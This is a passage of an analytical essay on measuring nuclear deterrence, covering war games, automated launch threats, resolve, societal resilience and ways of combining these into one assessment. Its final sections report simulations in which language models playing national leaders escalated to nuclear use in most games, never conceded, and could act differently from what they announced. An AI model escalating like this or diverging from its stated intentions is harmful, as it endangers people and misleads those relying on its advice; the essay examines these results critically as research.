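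War games put experienced people closer to a real decision. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. The players knew that nobody would die, so the games are better evidence of how people reason under pressure than of what they would do in a real crisis.

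### An experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a close equivalent of Schelling's discarded steering wheel. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin would make the final decision in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the second version, that the system was switched on.

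The first survey covered 800 members of the British public in September 2023. On average, people who read about the automated threat rated the probability of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also rated the probability of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11 percent of the other group.

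Some of this may have come from the wording, which stressed that a computer rather than Putin would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey, of about 1,060 people, in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. The difference in willingness to back down went in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they put the scenario to 117 British members of parliament. Each MP also considered an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear weapons:

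| Russian threat | Average estimated chance of nuclear use | Average opposition to crossing the red line, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous warning | 34% | 2.5 |
| Explicit, Putin decides | 39% | 2.8 |
| Explicit, automated | 39% | 3.0 |

MPs thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated. But support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when it was automated, a difference of only ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify.

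In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Both effects were clear in the first public survey, but only the increase in credibility was clear in the second, and only the greater willingness to back down was clear among MPs.

The scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe. A real government would have to judge whether the machine existed and was switched on. Few of the Soviet Union's enemies, for example, knew about its Perimeter system. Automation may also add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack than to the threat in the experiment, which protected an invasion and was harder to believe without automation.

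Automation can also weaken deterrence. As Perry World House explains, a deterrent threat has to reassure the other side that it will be safe if it complies. An opponent that fears an automated system might launch by mistake has less reason to think that holding back will protect it.

### Afghanistan in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022

The United States has recently both overestimated and underestimated other countries' will to fight. In July 2021 President Joe Biden said that a Taliban takeover of Afghanistan was not inevitable, and contrasted the government's 300,000 well-equipped troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters. US intelligence was more pessimistic, but in the second week of August officials still told reporters that Kabul might hold out for up to 90 days, and the city fell on 15 August.

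Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following February, the comparison of forces pointed to a quick Russian victory. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The city did not fall, and in March Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part".

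An analyst who relied on numbers of troops and weapons would have overestimated the Afghan government and underestimated Ukraine. Political will explains only part of those errors. Many Afghan soldiers existed only on the payroll, and the rest lost American air support and the contractors who maintained their aircraft. Russia's army planned its attack badly. When Afghan soldiers surrendered because nobody had sent them food or ammunition, they seemed to lack will, but the cause was partly a lack of capability.

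The two cases give strong reason not to infer resolve from material strength. They are weaker evidence about nuclear retaliation because they concerned whether hundreds of thousands of people would keep fighting, whereas a nuclear launch might require only a leader and a submarine crew to act within a few hours.

### RAND's will-to-fight method

Three years before Kabul fell, RAND published two studies of how to make such judgements. *Will to Fight* (2018), by Ben Connable and colleagues, deals with military units. It defines will to fight as the disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere when needed. Its model has 29 main factors, including soldiers' motives, unit cohesion, leadership, training and support from the state.

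The companion study, *National Will to Fight* (2018), by Michael McNerney and colleagues, examines whether a government will keep fighting as success becomes less likely or the necessary sacrifices grow. It covers factors such as the stakes, the type of government, national identity and help from allies.

The method is a structured checklist. An analyst gathers evidence on each factor, judges how it affects the will to fight in the case at hand, and records the reasons. The checklist does not produce a probability. Two analysts who disagree can use it to identify the factor they disagree about, and an analyst who knows only the number of tanks can see how much other evidence is missing.

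Connable and his colleagues recommended that American forces adopt a common definition of will to fight and include it in their estimates of combat effectiveness. The misjudgements of 2021 and 2022 suggest that the people making the most important estimates had not adopted the idea. In May 2022 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the National Intelligence Council would examine how agencies assess both the will and the capacity to fight. The council's work is mostly classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether its assessments have improved.

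Published research is still cautious about measuring resolve. In their 2026 comparison of American allies, Wild and Fraser use indirect indicators, such as defence spending, military personnel per 1,000 people and the quality of government, and do not combine them into one score. They argue that will to fight becomes visible only in behaviour, such as whether people obey mobilisation orders and tolerate losses. Most of that behaviour can be observed only once a war has started.

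Much of RAND's checklist would need replacing for a nuclear decision. An analyst of State B would want to know who would make the decision if the leader died, what instructions those people already have, whether crews would obey, and what State B would have left to protect.

### Before and after an attack

All of this evidence comes from before a nuclear attack, and an attack could strengthen or weaken a leader's resolve. Anger might drive a cautious leader to retaliate, while one who had always promised to retaliate might hold back to save the millions of citizens still alive. The decision might also fall to a successor. After the strikes of February 2026, Iran's successors carried on the war, but they had only conventional missiles to fire and did not face a nuclear reply.

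Analysts also cannot check a measure of nuclear resolve against results. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather, but no country has ever retaliated with nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has suffered a nuclear attack. According to reporting that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, US intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia gave up the southern city of Kherson in November 2022, but its forces made an organised withdrawal rather than collapsing, so nobody knows whether the estimate was good.

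This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for resolve, but analysts who leave resolve out and go straight from surviving weapons to arriving warheads are assuming a 100 percent probability that leaders would retaliate. Callaghan and Healey's different answers show that this is too high as a general rule. Giving a wide range with reasons is more honest, and it may be precise enough for the decision at hand.

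Suppose an analyst thinks State B's enemy would put the chance that its leader is willing to retaliate somewhere between 40 and 90 percent. With a 70 percent chance that the order gets through, the enemy would expect retaliation with a probability of between 28 and 63 percent. Whether that is enough depends on how the cost of retaliation compares with what the enemy would gain by attacking:

| Cost of retaliation to the enemy | Minimum belief in the leader's willingness that deters |
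|---|---|
| 20 times the gain | 7% |
| 3 times the gain | 48% |
| 1.5 times the gain | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the enemy loses nothing by waiting and compares only average gains and losses. In the first case, the analyst's whole range is high enough to deter, so further work on the leader's character would be wasted. In the last case, the whole range is too low. The outcome depends on resolve only in the middle case, where the threshold falls inside the range.

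State B might also be able to make the question less important by improving its command network. If the chance of an order getting through rose from 70 to 90 percent, the middle threshold would fall from 48 to 37 percent, just below the bottom of the analyst's range.

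## Whether societal resilience can be assessed

Societal resilience is the ability of a population, government and infrastructure to keep working after an attack. State B's command network is part of it, because a launch order needs surviving officials, transmitters and electricity. Food stocks, hospitals and public trust would make little difference to whether State B's submarines fired in the first few hours, but they could matter a great deal before a war or in a long one.

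### When resilience would matter

Analysts who call a country resilient may mean any of four things:

| Role of resilience | When it matters | Effect on nuclear retaliation within hours |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping government and communications working | Minutes to days after an attack | Direct, because someone has to send the order |
| Sustaining a long conventional war | Months to years | None |
| Resisting coercion, such as a blockade | Weeks to years | None |
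| Changing how much damage a state would accept | Before an attack, and between attacks | Indirect, through leaders' decisions |

Even for command, how long the system must last depends on the plan. Leaders in a bunker with three days of fuel could send an order on the day of the attack, but not after waiting a week to be sure who had attacked.

Resilience to coercion matters most where a nuclear threat is hard to believe. Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues warn in *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, a summary of a December 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that China could blockade Taiwan even if it were still deterred from invading. Few people would expect anyone to start a nuclear war over a blockade, so Taiwan's stocks of food and fuel would help determine how long it could hold out. The workshop participants also worried that some NATO countries could withstand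 a long war with Russia much better than others.

Accepting damage works differently because the attacker's resilience matters as well as the victim's. If the attacker could absorb seven warheads and recover, State B's peacetime force would deter it less. State B's leader would have less to lose by retaliating if the state could protect its people from a second attack.

### The dispute over Soviet civil defence

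In the 1970s some American analysts argued that the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities before a nuclear war and lose far fewer people than the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) described a serious programme, with more than 100,000 full-time staff and enough blast shelters for about 110,000 officials. Other shelters could hold 10 to 20 percent of the people in the larger cities. But many citizens were apathetic, new factories often stood next to old ones, and the CIA had no evidence that any large city had practised an evacuation.

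The CIA also simulated American retaliation after a Soviet first strike. If the Soviet Union had only a few hours to prepare, well over 100 million of its people would be killed or injured. Two or three days of evacuation would cut that number by more than half, and a week or more would reduce it to the low tens of millions.

Other estimates varied even more. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study that the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Senate, compares figures from the aircraft and missile manufacturer Boeing with those of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The table converts Boeing's percentages using a Soviet population of about 260 million:

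| Source | What happens | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Full evacuation, and people build simple shelters | 2%, or about 5 million |
| Boeing | Full evacuation, without protection from fallout | 8%, or about 21 million |
| Boeing | City-dwellers walk for a day and do not dig shelters | 27%, or about 70 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation | 25–35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation, but the United States attacks the evacuees | About 50 million |
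| ACDA | Completely successful evacuation, but the United States fires its reserve weapons at the evacuees and explodes them at ground level | 70–85 million |

The highest estimate is about 16 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about how much time people would have to dig shelters and whether the United States would try to kill evacuees. Better information about Soviet shelters could not have settled either question.

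The CIA made assumptions that favoured the Soviet Union: American forces would stay at peacetime readiness while the Soviets evacuated their cities, and American strikes would not target the population. It counted casualties for only the first month and did not evaluate whether the Soviet government could keep functioning, which would have mattered more than the number of civilian survivors for retaliation within hours.

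### What the casualty estimates left out

OTA concluded that the effects of nuclear war that nobody can calculate matter at least as much as those analysts calculate. For example, military planners counted blast damage but left out fires, because fires depend on the weather and on how houses are built.

OTA also expected conditions to get worse after the attack. Survivors would live off their stocks while trying to restore production. OTA called this a race to achieve viability, the point at which production covers consumption and replaces worn-out equipment.

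Suppose survivors need 100 units of goods a month, and their remaining factories make 40 in the first month. If production grows by 5 units a month, closing the gap takes a year and uses up 390 units of stocks. Survivors with 300 units would run out in the seventh month. If production grew by 7.5 units a month, they would need only 270, so their stocks would last. Both societies start with the same stocks and factories, so an inventory taken the day after the attack would be the same for each.

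OTA found that shelters could save lives, but only if people also had food, water, medical supplies and some kind of order. The United States nominally had more than enough fallout shelter space for its whole population, so an index that counted shelter spaces would have given it a perfect score. Yet OTA wrote that "no one at all" believed American civil defence was effective.

OTA also examined a much smaller attack, in which ten Soviet missiles carried 80 warheads to American oil refineries. It would have destroyed 64 percent of the country's refining capacity and killed about 5 million people. A similar American attack would have destroyed 73 percent of Soviet capacity but killed about 1 million, partly because Soviet refineries tended to be farther from homes. OTA thought an economy could recover from such an attack, though the damage and social disruption could be immense.

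An attacker therefore cannot know how well its own society would cope with retaliation. OTA thought it reasonable to suppose that this uncertainty helps to deter. That is plausible for a cautious leader, but one who believed optimistic figures like Boeing's might draw the opposite conclusion.

### When protection looks like preparation for a first strike

Evacuation helps most if a government knows when the war will start. The Soviet Union would have needed two or three days to empty most of its cities, so it could have protected its people before its own first strike but not against a surprise American one. An opponent could therefore see an evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming.

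Kent's formula for the cost of a war shows how evacuation could affect a crisis. In the earlier example, State B's enemy does better by striking first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 38 percent. Suppose evacuation would halve the damage the enemy suffers from State B's retaliation, but only if the enemy strikes first. Its cost of striking first would fall from 0.26 to 0.16, and the threshold would drop to 23 percent.

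This assumes that State B does not react. The CIA noted that Soviet preparations could lead an opponent to raise its readiness. If State B saw the evacuation and put its forces on alert, its retaliation would do twice as much damage. That would cancel the benefit of the evacuation and return the enemy's threshold to 38 percent.

The CIA did not believe that civil defence would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because those leaders could not be confident that it would work. This is a good answer to the fear that the programme showed aggressive intent, but a weaker one to the danger of misreading an evacuation in a crisis. A government that feared an attack would have the same reason to move its people as a government that was planning one. Permanent shelters and food stocks near people's homes are less alarming because people can use them without visibly moving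 days in advance.

### NATO's baseline requirements

NATO's interest in civil preparedness revived after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Clingendael's *NATO and resilience* (2025) warns that adversaries who doubt the alliance's ability to withstand a major shock may be willing to test it. In 2016 the allies agreed on seven baseline requirements, set out in NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024):

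- continuity of government and critical government services
- energy supplies
- the ability to handle uncontrolled movements of people
- food and water
- the ability to deal with mass casualties and health crises
- civil communications
- transport

Failures in government continuity, energy or communications could affect nuclear retaliation within hours. The other areas of societal resilience mainly affect the population's survival and NATO's ability to fight a longer war. Civilian companies provide about 90 percent of the transport for large military operations, so an army with plenty of tanks could still be unable to move them.

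The requirements set out what governments should examine, but as the Atlantic Council points out, there is no official level at which a country counts as resilient. NATO's (2026) guidance on working with private companies is voluntary and recommends measures such as constantly updated supply records, backup systems and joint repair plans.

Restoration time, or how long it takes to get a service running again, is probably the most useful measure because it describes a result. But restoration time depends on the damage. A power company that repairs its lines within a day of a storm may take months to replace a large transformer that a missile has destroyed.

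Stocks are easier to count, usually in days of supply, but the accuracy of that figure depends on assumptions about how quickly people would use the stocks and whether trucks could deliver them. Assessments can also overstate the benefit of redundancy. If two communication links each have an independent 90 percent chance of surviving, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. But if both run through the same building and the main danger is an attack on that building, the chance is closer to 10 percent.

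*Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Russia's energy minister listed mobile generators and stocks of equipment as preparations for breakdowns. But his ministry acknowledged in a draft decree that sabotage directly affects the production of electricity and heat. The generators provide real redundancy, but a list of them does not show how long a city would be without heating.

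Trust and willingness to serve are harder to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they trust the government or would fight for their country, or they can count reservists. But reservist numbers partly reflect conscription laws, so a large reserve does not prove that its members would serve willingly.

### A study of 37 allied countries

Wild and Fraser compared all 32 NATO members and five American allies in Asia and the Pacific for the Marine Corps University's journal. Their material indicators include population, income per person, defence spending, troops, reserves and spending on space. The social and institutional indicators include energy imports, cyber security, education, trust in government, corruption, government effectiveness and democracy.

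Some of these indicators are only loosely related to what they represent. For example, the rating for vulnerability to disinformation combines education levels with social media use but does not measure whether people believe false stories. The trust figures come from a 2020 survey, taken during the pandemic.

There is also a discrepancy in the data on military personnel. Wild and Fraser describe their figure for personnel per 1,000 people as including reserves and paramilitary forces, but the published values match active troops alone. Adding the other forces from their own data changes the comparison considerably:

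| Country | Active troops per 1,000 people | With reserves and paramilitaries | Trust in government | Government effectiveness (about −2.5 to 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 9.7 | 128 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Finland | 4.2 | 52 | 81% | 1.7 |
| Greece | 13.7 | 35 | 41% | 0.1 |
| Philippines | 1.3 | 14 | 83% | 0.2 |
| United States | 3.9 | 6 | 53% | 1.2 |

Wild and Fraser found that countries with similar forces or defence budgets could differ greatly in the conditions that support endurance. The Nordic countries and Estonia generally combined effective government with high trust or strong education. Greece had large forces but much weaker institutions. These findings about peacetime conditions are sensible, but the study did not test whether the indicators predict how long a country would fight.

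That is partly why Wild and Fraser refused to build a composite index. They think will to fight emerges from interacting conditions and varies with history and politics, so a single measure would be misleading. In their view, trust achieves little without a competent administration, but an average would let the Philippines' high trust make up for its weak government.

They publish each country's average rank across the indicators and warn that these averages are neither an index nor a prediction. The United States ranks first and Finland second, but the margin is so small that counting reserves in the personnel figure could reverse their order.

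The study treats nuclear weapons as part of a country's circumstances rather than as a measure of its will. People may tolerate heavier conventional losses if they trust the deterrent to ensure their country's survival, or they may see little point in those losses if they expect nuclear weapons to decide the war.

### Ukraine's endurance since 2022

Ukraine, which was not in the study, resisted the 2022 invasion much more strongly than American intelligence had expected. Ukrainians mobilised quickly, and the country was still fighting more than four years later. Yet in 2018 the polling company Gallup had found that only 9 percent of Ukrainians had confidence in their national government, the lowest share in the world. An analyst who treated trust as a fixed national trait would not have expected Ukraine to hold out for long.

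Ukraine's power system is the best-documented test of societal resilience. Russia had struck it 5,796 times by February 2026, according to *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*, a UA.News summary of a study by the research group Green Deal Ukraine. At the worst point of the previous winter, conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts, while peak demand was about 18 gigawatts.

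Without imports or other sources, Ukraine could have met only 58 to 67 percent of peak demand. If operators had shared the shortage equally, everyone would have had electricity for about 14 to 16 hours a day, which is a severe hardship but far from a collapse of the grid. Green Deal Ukraine credits physical protection, quick repairs, equipment reserves and the work of energy staff. It also reports a 25 to 30 percent shortage of personnel at critical sites, which a count of power stations would not show.

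Ukraine prepared for the winter of 2026–27 with 57 percent of the generating capacity it had in February 2022, according to a Ukraine Facility Platform study reported by the Ukrainian news site Glavred. The study argues that repair speed, protection against repeated strikes and backups for fuel and water systems matter more than capacity in determining how the country gets through the winter. It also describes Russia's attacks as attempted coercion, meant to win concessions in negotiations through the threat of long blackouts.

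Forecasts for that winter depend heavily on what Russia does. The Ukrainian research centre DiXi Group expects shortages in 8 percent of hours if the weather is mild and there is no major new damage, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*. If Russia intensifies its attacks, the figure rises to 68 percent. An analyst therefore cannot measure resilience in advance as a fixed quantity and then compare it with any attack.

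In November 2026, the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions. The total reflects impressive repair work but also frequent power failures, and it may count some households more than once.

Public support is harder to summarise because survey results depend on the question asked. Wild and Fraser report that opinion surveys show sustained support for resistance despite casualties and destruction. But Gallup found that the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2025, when 69 percent wanted negotiations to end the war as soon as possible. People who want negotiations may still reject Russia's terms, serve in the army or repair power lines. An analyst who relied on either survey result alone would misjudge how Ukrainians were behaving.

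### From conventional bombing to nuclear attack

Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that a society can endure years of conventional attack despite poor peacetime indicators, but much weaker evidence about nuclear war. Ukraine lost 43 percent of its available generating capacity over more than four years and had time between attacks to repair equipment and import electricity. In OTA's example, ten missiles destroy 64 percent of a country's oil refining capacity at once.

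Repair crews are central to Ukraine's endurance, but after a nuclear attack, fallout could keep such crews away from a damaged site for days or weeks, and many of their members might be dead. Help from elsewhere would also be less certain if other regions or neighbouring countries were under attack. OTA found that even if only one city were hit and the rest of the country could help, there would not be enough medical care for the injured.

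The resilience that matters within hours is easier to test. State B could cut the outside power to a command bunker without warning the staff, remove the leader and one communication link from an exercise, and time how long the deputies take to send an order. State B would know that its estimate was too high if they failed, but success would give it only an upper limit on wartime performance, because the bunker would not be under attack.

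## Combining forces, resolve and resilience in one assessment

An analyst studying State B now has an estimate of its surviving weapons, a wide range for its leader's willingness to retaliate, and some evidence about how long its command network would last. A government choosing between missiles and bunkers needs a single judgement based on all three. Scoring each element and averaging the scores can give a badly wrong answer, although it is the easiest method.

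Suppose a state scores 0.9 for its forces, 0 for resolve and 0.9 for resilience, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.6, but a 0 for resolve means its leader would never order retaliation, so an attacker would have nothing to fear. A state that scored 0.6 on all three would have the same average and might be very dangerous to attack.

Multiplying the scores would correctly give zero in this case but would be misleading in others. If resilience includes food stocks, a state with well-hidden submarines, a determined leader and empty granaries would also score close to zero, although it could retaliate within hours. How the scores should be combined depends on how each factor affects the result.

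### Five methods compared

Analysts have several alternatives to an index:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | A score and a weight for each factor | One number or a ranking | High scores can hide a fatal weakness |
| Conditional probabilities | The chance of each step, given the steps before it | The chance of a specific result | Analysts may miss a step, overlook links between steps or guess the inputs |
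| Net assessment | Force totals, history, doctrine and long-term trends | A written judgement of who is gaining an advantage and why | Experts can read the same evidence differently |
| Structured expert judgement | Separate estimates and reasons from several experts | A range of estimates, sometimes pooled into one | Experts may share a bias or lack relevant experience |
| War game | A scenario, rules and players | Decisions and the reasons for them | One game is one story, and the players are in no danger |

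An index is still useful for tracking one country over time or deciding which countries to study more closely, but it is a poor measure of deterrence.

Conditional probabilities suit retaliation better because retaliation is a sequence of steps, and the probability of a step can depend on the attack. Suppose State B's leader is 90 percent likely to retaliate if the enemy destroys cities but 40 percent likely if it hits only remote bases. Because the enemy chooses which attack to make, the right figure for an attack on the bases is 40 percent, not the 65 percent average.

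### The 2014 review

The National Research Council's *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014), which the US Air Force requested, is a good guide to the non-material side of the problem. It found that Cold War analysts had largely assumed that massive physical power would deter, so they put more effort into estimating what weapons would do than how people would perceive them.

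The review concluded that no single method was enough and recommended combining several, including profiles of leaders, systematic analysis of their speeches, abstract models and games. It also recommended that the Air Force learn to work with deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. But it found that the Air Force had too few people trained to do any of this.

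An adversary's decision also depends on internal politics, nationalism, pride and rationality, which the National Research Council said outsiders cannot easily influence. Actions meant to deter can have the opposite effect if the other side sees them as aggressive. An analyst who adds missiles to a model and assumes deterrence must improve will miss this.

Averaging can mislead even when the scores are carefully designed. One tool in the review is a scale that researchers have long used to code what governments say and do to each other. It assigns −10 to using force, −5 to threatening, −2 to protesting, +5 to promising and +6 to yielding. A government that used force one day and yielded the next would average −2, the same score as a protest. Scholars disagree about whether the numbers measure real distances between actions or only rank them, in which case averaging them makes no sense.

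The committee also rated how useful each group of methods was for different problems, but said that the ratings had "no pretense of rigor". The warning was sensible, because readers could otherwise have treated the ratings as another index. The review's main limitation is that it deliberately left out the physical effects of weapons. It improves the human part of an assessment but doesn't show how to combine it with the calculation of surviving forces.

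### Elder's model of deterrence failure

Elder (2021), in *Modeling Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure*, tried to put both halves into one structure. Robert Elder, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general at George Mason University, wrote it for a Pentagon office after US Strategic Command asked for a study of deterrence risks. His model starts with two probabilities:

- **The adversary thinks it needs to act.** This depends on what it would lose by holding back, including missed opportunities, and on what it would gain from restraint.
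- **The adversary expects to come out ahead, even after the United States responds.** This depends on whether it thinks its action would succeed and whether it could bear the cost of the response.

Elder breaks these down further and identifies seven factors that the United States can influence. They include how threatening it appears, what it offers in return for restraint, how well it can defend itself and how credible its response would be. Surviving weapons and resolve both affect the credibility of the response, which is only one of the seven factors. A country could therefore have an excellent retaliatory force and still face an attack because its opponent was desperate.

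Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a calm year that State B's enemy will feel a need to attack, and a 4 percent chance that it would then expect to gain more than it lost. The risk of an attack is 0.2 percent. In a crisis, the chance that the enemy feels a need to attack might rise to 50 percent, which would raise the risk tenfold, to 2 percent, without any change in State B's forces. Desperate leaders may also convince themselves that an attack will work. If this raised the chance that they expect to gain from 4 to 10 percent, the risk would be 5 percent, 25 times the original figure.

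Those numbers are invented, and Elder's text gives no values for the model's probabilities. The model is most useful as a checklist of which beliefs matter and how they connect. The probabilities would be hard to estimate, partly because people disagree about what the United States is trying to prevent. Elder found that even the specialists interviewed for the study had no shared understanding of which attacks would threaten the country's survival.

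### Net assessment and expert judgement

Net assessment compares two or more sides over a long period to judge where their competition is heading. At the December 2025 workshop at Livermore, participants contrasted it with the conventional approach of setting numerical requirements, such as a ratio of warheads, and checking whether a country meets them. Conventional analysts had often dismissed early predictions of China's rise as inconsistent with the data of the time. Analysts using net assessment looked at the industrial growth and learning that would eventually change the data.

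The method can include resolve and resilience because it does not require every factor to be expressed as a number, but its conclusions are hard to check. Arroyo and colleagues call net assessments of today's three-way nuclear competition "more art than science". Some experts at the workshop judged that the United States had both the ability and the resolve to deter its enemies and prevail in a war, while others thought it had only one of the two or that it had neither.

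Structured expert judgement makes such disagreements easier to use. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing from the others. They then compare reasons and revise their estimates. An organiser can also ask questions with known answers to find out whose estimates deserve more weight.

Pooling the estimates brings back the problem of averages. Suppose five experts put the chance that State B's leader would retaliate at 20 percent and five put it at 80 percent. None of them believes the average, 50 percent. The National Research Council similarly warns that when a large group splits into two camps, pooling their opinions can produce a misleading figure. Reporting both camps and what they disagree about would be more helpful, because one new piece of evidence might show which is right.

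### What a war game can add

A war game can show how judgements about forces and resolve affect each other. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, ran a game about a war over Taiwan in 2030. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes how 15 people with backgrounds in policy, politics and defence split into American and Chinese teams and played four turns.

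The American team moved nuclear-capable aircraft into South Korea and Japan in the first turn. The Chinese team repeatedly ignored such signals, judging that Washington lacked the resolve to act on them. In the last turn, with its conventional weapons and jet fuel nearly gone, the American team used nuclear weapons against Chinese air bases. The Chinese players said afterwards that this would not have made them give in.

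The game showed how the Chinese team came to ignore an American nuclear threat and why the American team eventually carried one out, which a count of weapons would not have shown. But one game cannot show how often this would happen, and it is weak evidence about Beijing because the people who judged American resolve to be low were only playing Chinese leaders. The participants' average confidence that the United States would prevail fell from 42 percent before the game to 33 percent afterwards. That drop shows how the game changed these players' views, and a different group might have played it very differently.

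### A range for State B

On alert, State B delivers an average of 20 warheads if its leader always orders retaliation. That figure already includes the 70 percent chance that an order gets through. The table adds the leader's willingness as a separate step and assumes that an order reaches either all the forces or none:

| Chance that retaliation is ordered | Average number of warheads arriving | Chance of no retaliation |
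|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 31% |

None of these averages describes a typical outcome. Either State B does not retaliate, or an average of about 28 warheads arrive. The leader's willingness changes how likely each outcome is, but not the size of the retaliation.

The two results also help State B decide what to fix. If its leader is 99 percent likely to order retaliation, nearly all the risk of no retaliation comes from the command network. If the leader is only 50 percent likely to give the order, even a perfect network would leave a 50 percent chance of no retaliation.

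A single score based on the average would miss such differences. Suppose State B stayed at peacetime readiness but had a leader who was 99 percent likely to order retaliation and a network that worked 90 percent of the time. On average, about 10 warheads would arrive, the same number as with the alerted force and a leader who was 50 percent likely to give the order. But the chance of no retaliation would be about 11 percent instead of 65 percent.

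Giving only the middle of the range could also lead to the wrong conclusion about deterrence. Suppose the enemy would lose twice as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, so a chance of retaliation above 50 percent would deter it. The enemy is then deterred only if the leader's willingness is above 0.71, and more than two-fifths of the range is below that. An assessment that used only the middle of the range, about 0.75, would put the chance of retaliation at 52 percent and suggest that State B is safe.

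### Payne's simulated crises

Human war games are slow, and experienced players are hard to find. Language models can play many games quickly and generate written reasons for their decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three models in simulated nuclear crises: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. This made 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted as leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. In each turn, a model:

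1. assessed the situation and its opponent
2. predicted the opponent's next move
3. announced what it intended to do
4. chose an action, which could differ from the announcement

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation randomly replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had made the choice was told.

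Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side retreat. Payne examined 268 actions at the nuclear level, and opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. They de-escalated after 18 percent of the actions that reached tactical nuclear use. At least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

This is useful evidence about how these models behaved in this game. It says little about how often governments would back down, for several reasons:

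- **The rules rewarded escalation.** The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that stepped back could therefore expect to lose ground.
- **Changing the model or the deadline changed the results.** GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. A fixed fact about how nuclear powers behave would not depend on which company's software was playing.
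- **The models had nothing to lose.** They faced no voters and had no families in the cities they threatened.
- **The sample was small.** If the 268 actions were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. They came from only 21 games, so the real uncertainty is greater. Payne acknowledges that there were too few games to establish every finding with confidence.

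The 25 percent figure covers only cases in which one side had already taken a nuclear-level action, and it measures whether the other side then retreated. It is also not a success rate for deterrence, because when deterrence works well, a crisis may never get that far.

Payne thinks such simulations could become a powerful tool if researchers first compare them with human behaviour. Early comparisons are discouraging. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The best immediate use for Payne's method is to test AI systems that a government might otherwise trust for advice.

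### The Heritage Foundation's percentages

After its October game, the Heritage Foundation used a language model to simulate the same war many times. Keay and Peters (2026) gave GPT-5.1 long instructions that included their theory of limited nuclear war and data from the human game, and the model controlled both sides. Their paper, *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, reports the results as percentages.

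Keay and Peters ran the scenario 100 times for each of four situations, randomly varying several assumptions in each run, including how united America's allies were, how much risk each side would accept and how stable the governments were. In the baseline, China won 32 percent of the runs and the United States 21 percent. When they gave the United States more short-range nuclear weapons in the region, China won 19 percent and the United States 35 percent. They recommend that the United States expand and diversify this part of its arsenal.

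The difference between the two situations is probably too large to be due to chance alone. More runs would measure more precisely how often GPT-5.1 writes a given ending after reading these instructions, but they would not show whether the instructions describe a real war. Results that fit the theory are weak support for it, because the instructions contained the theory that the simulation was meant to test. Deterrence also depends on uncertainty about the opponent, and having one model play both sides removes much of that uncertainty.

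The simulation represented political resilience with a variable called "regime stability". In their paper, Keay and Peters list it among the randomised assumptions but do not give a scale for it or explain how it affected a run. They report that American nuclear weapons in the region "steadily eroded" China's political resilience. This describes the Chinese government in the model's stories, but it is not evidence of how resilient the real government would be.

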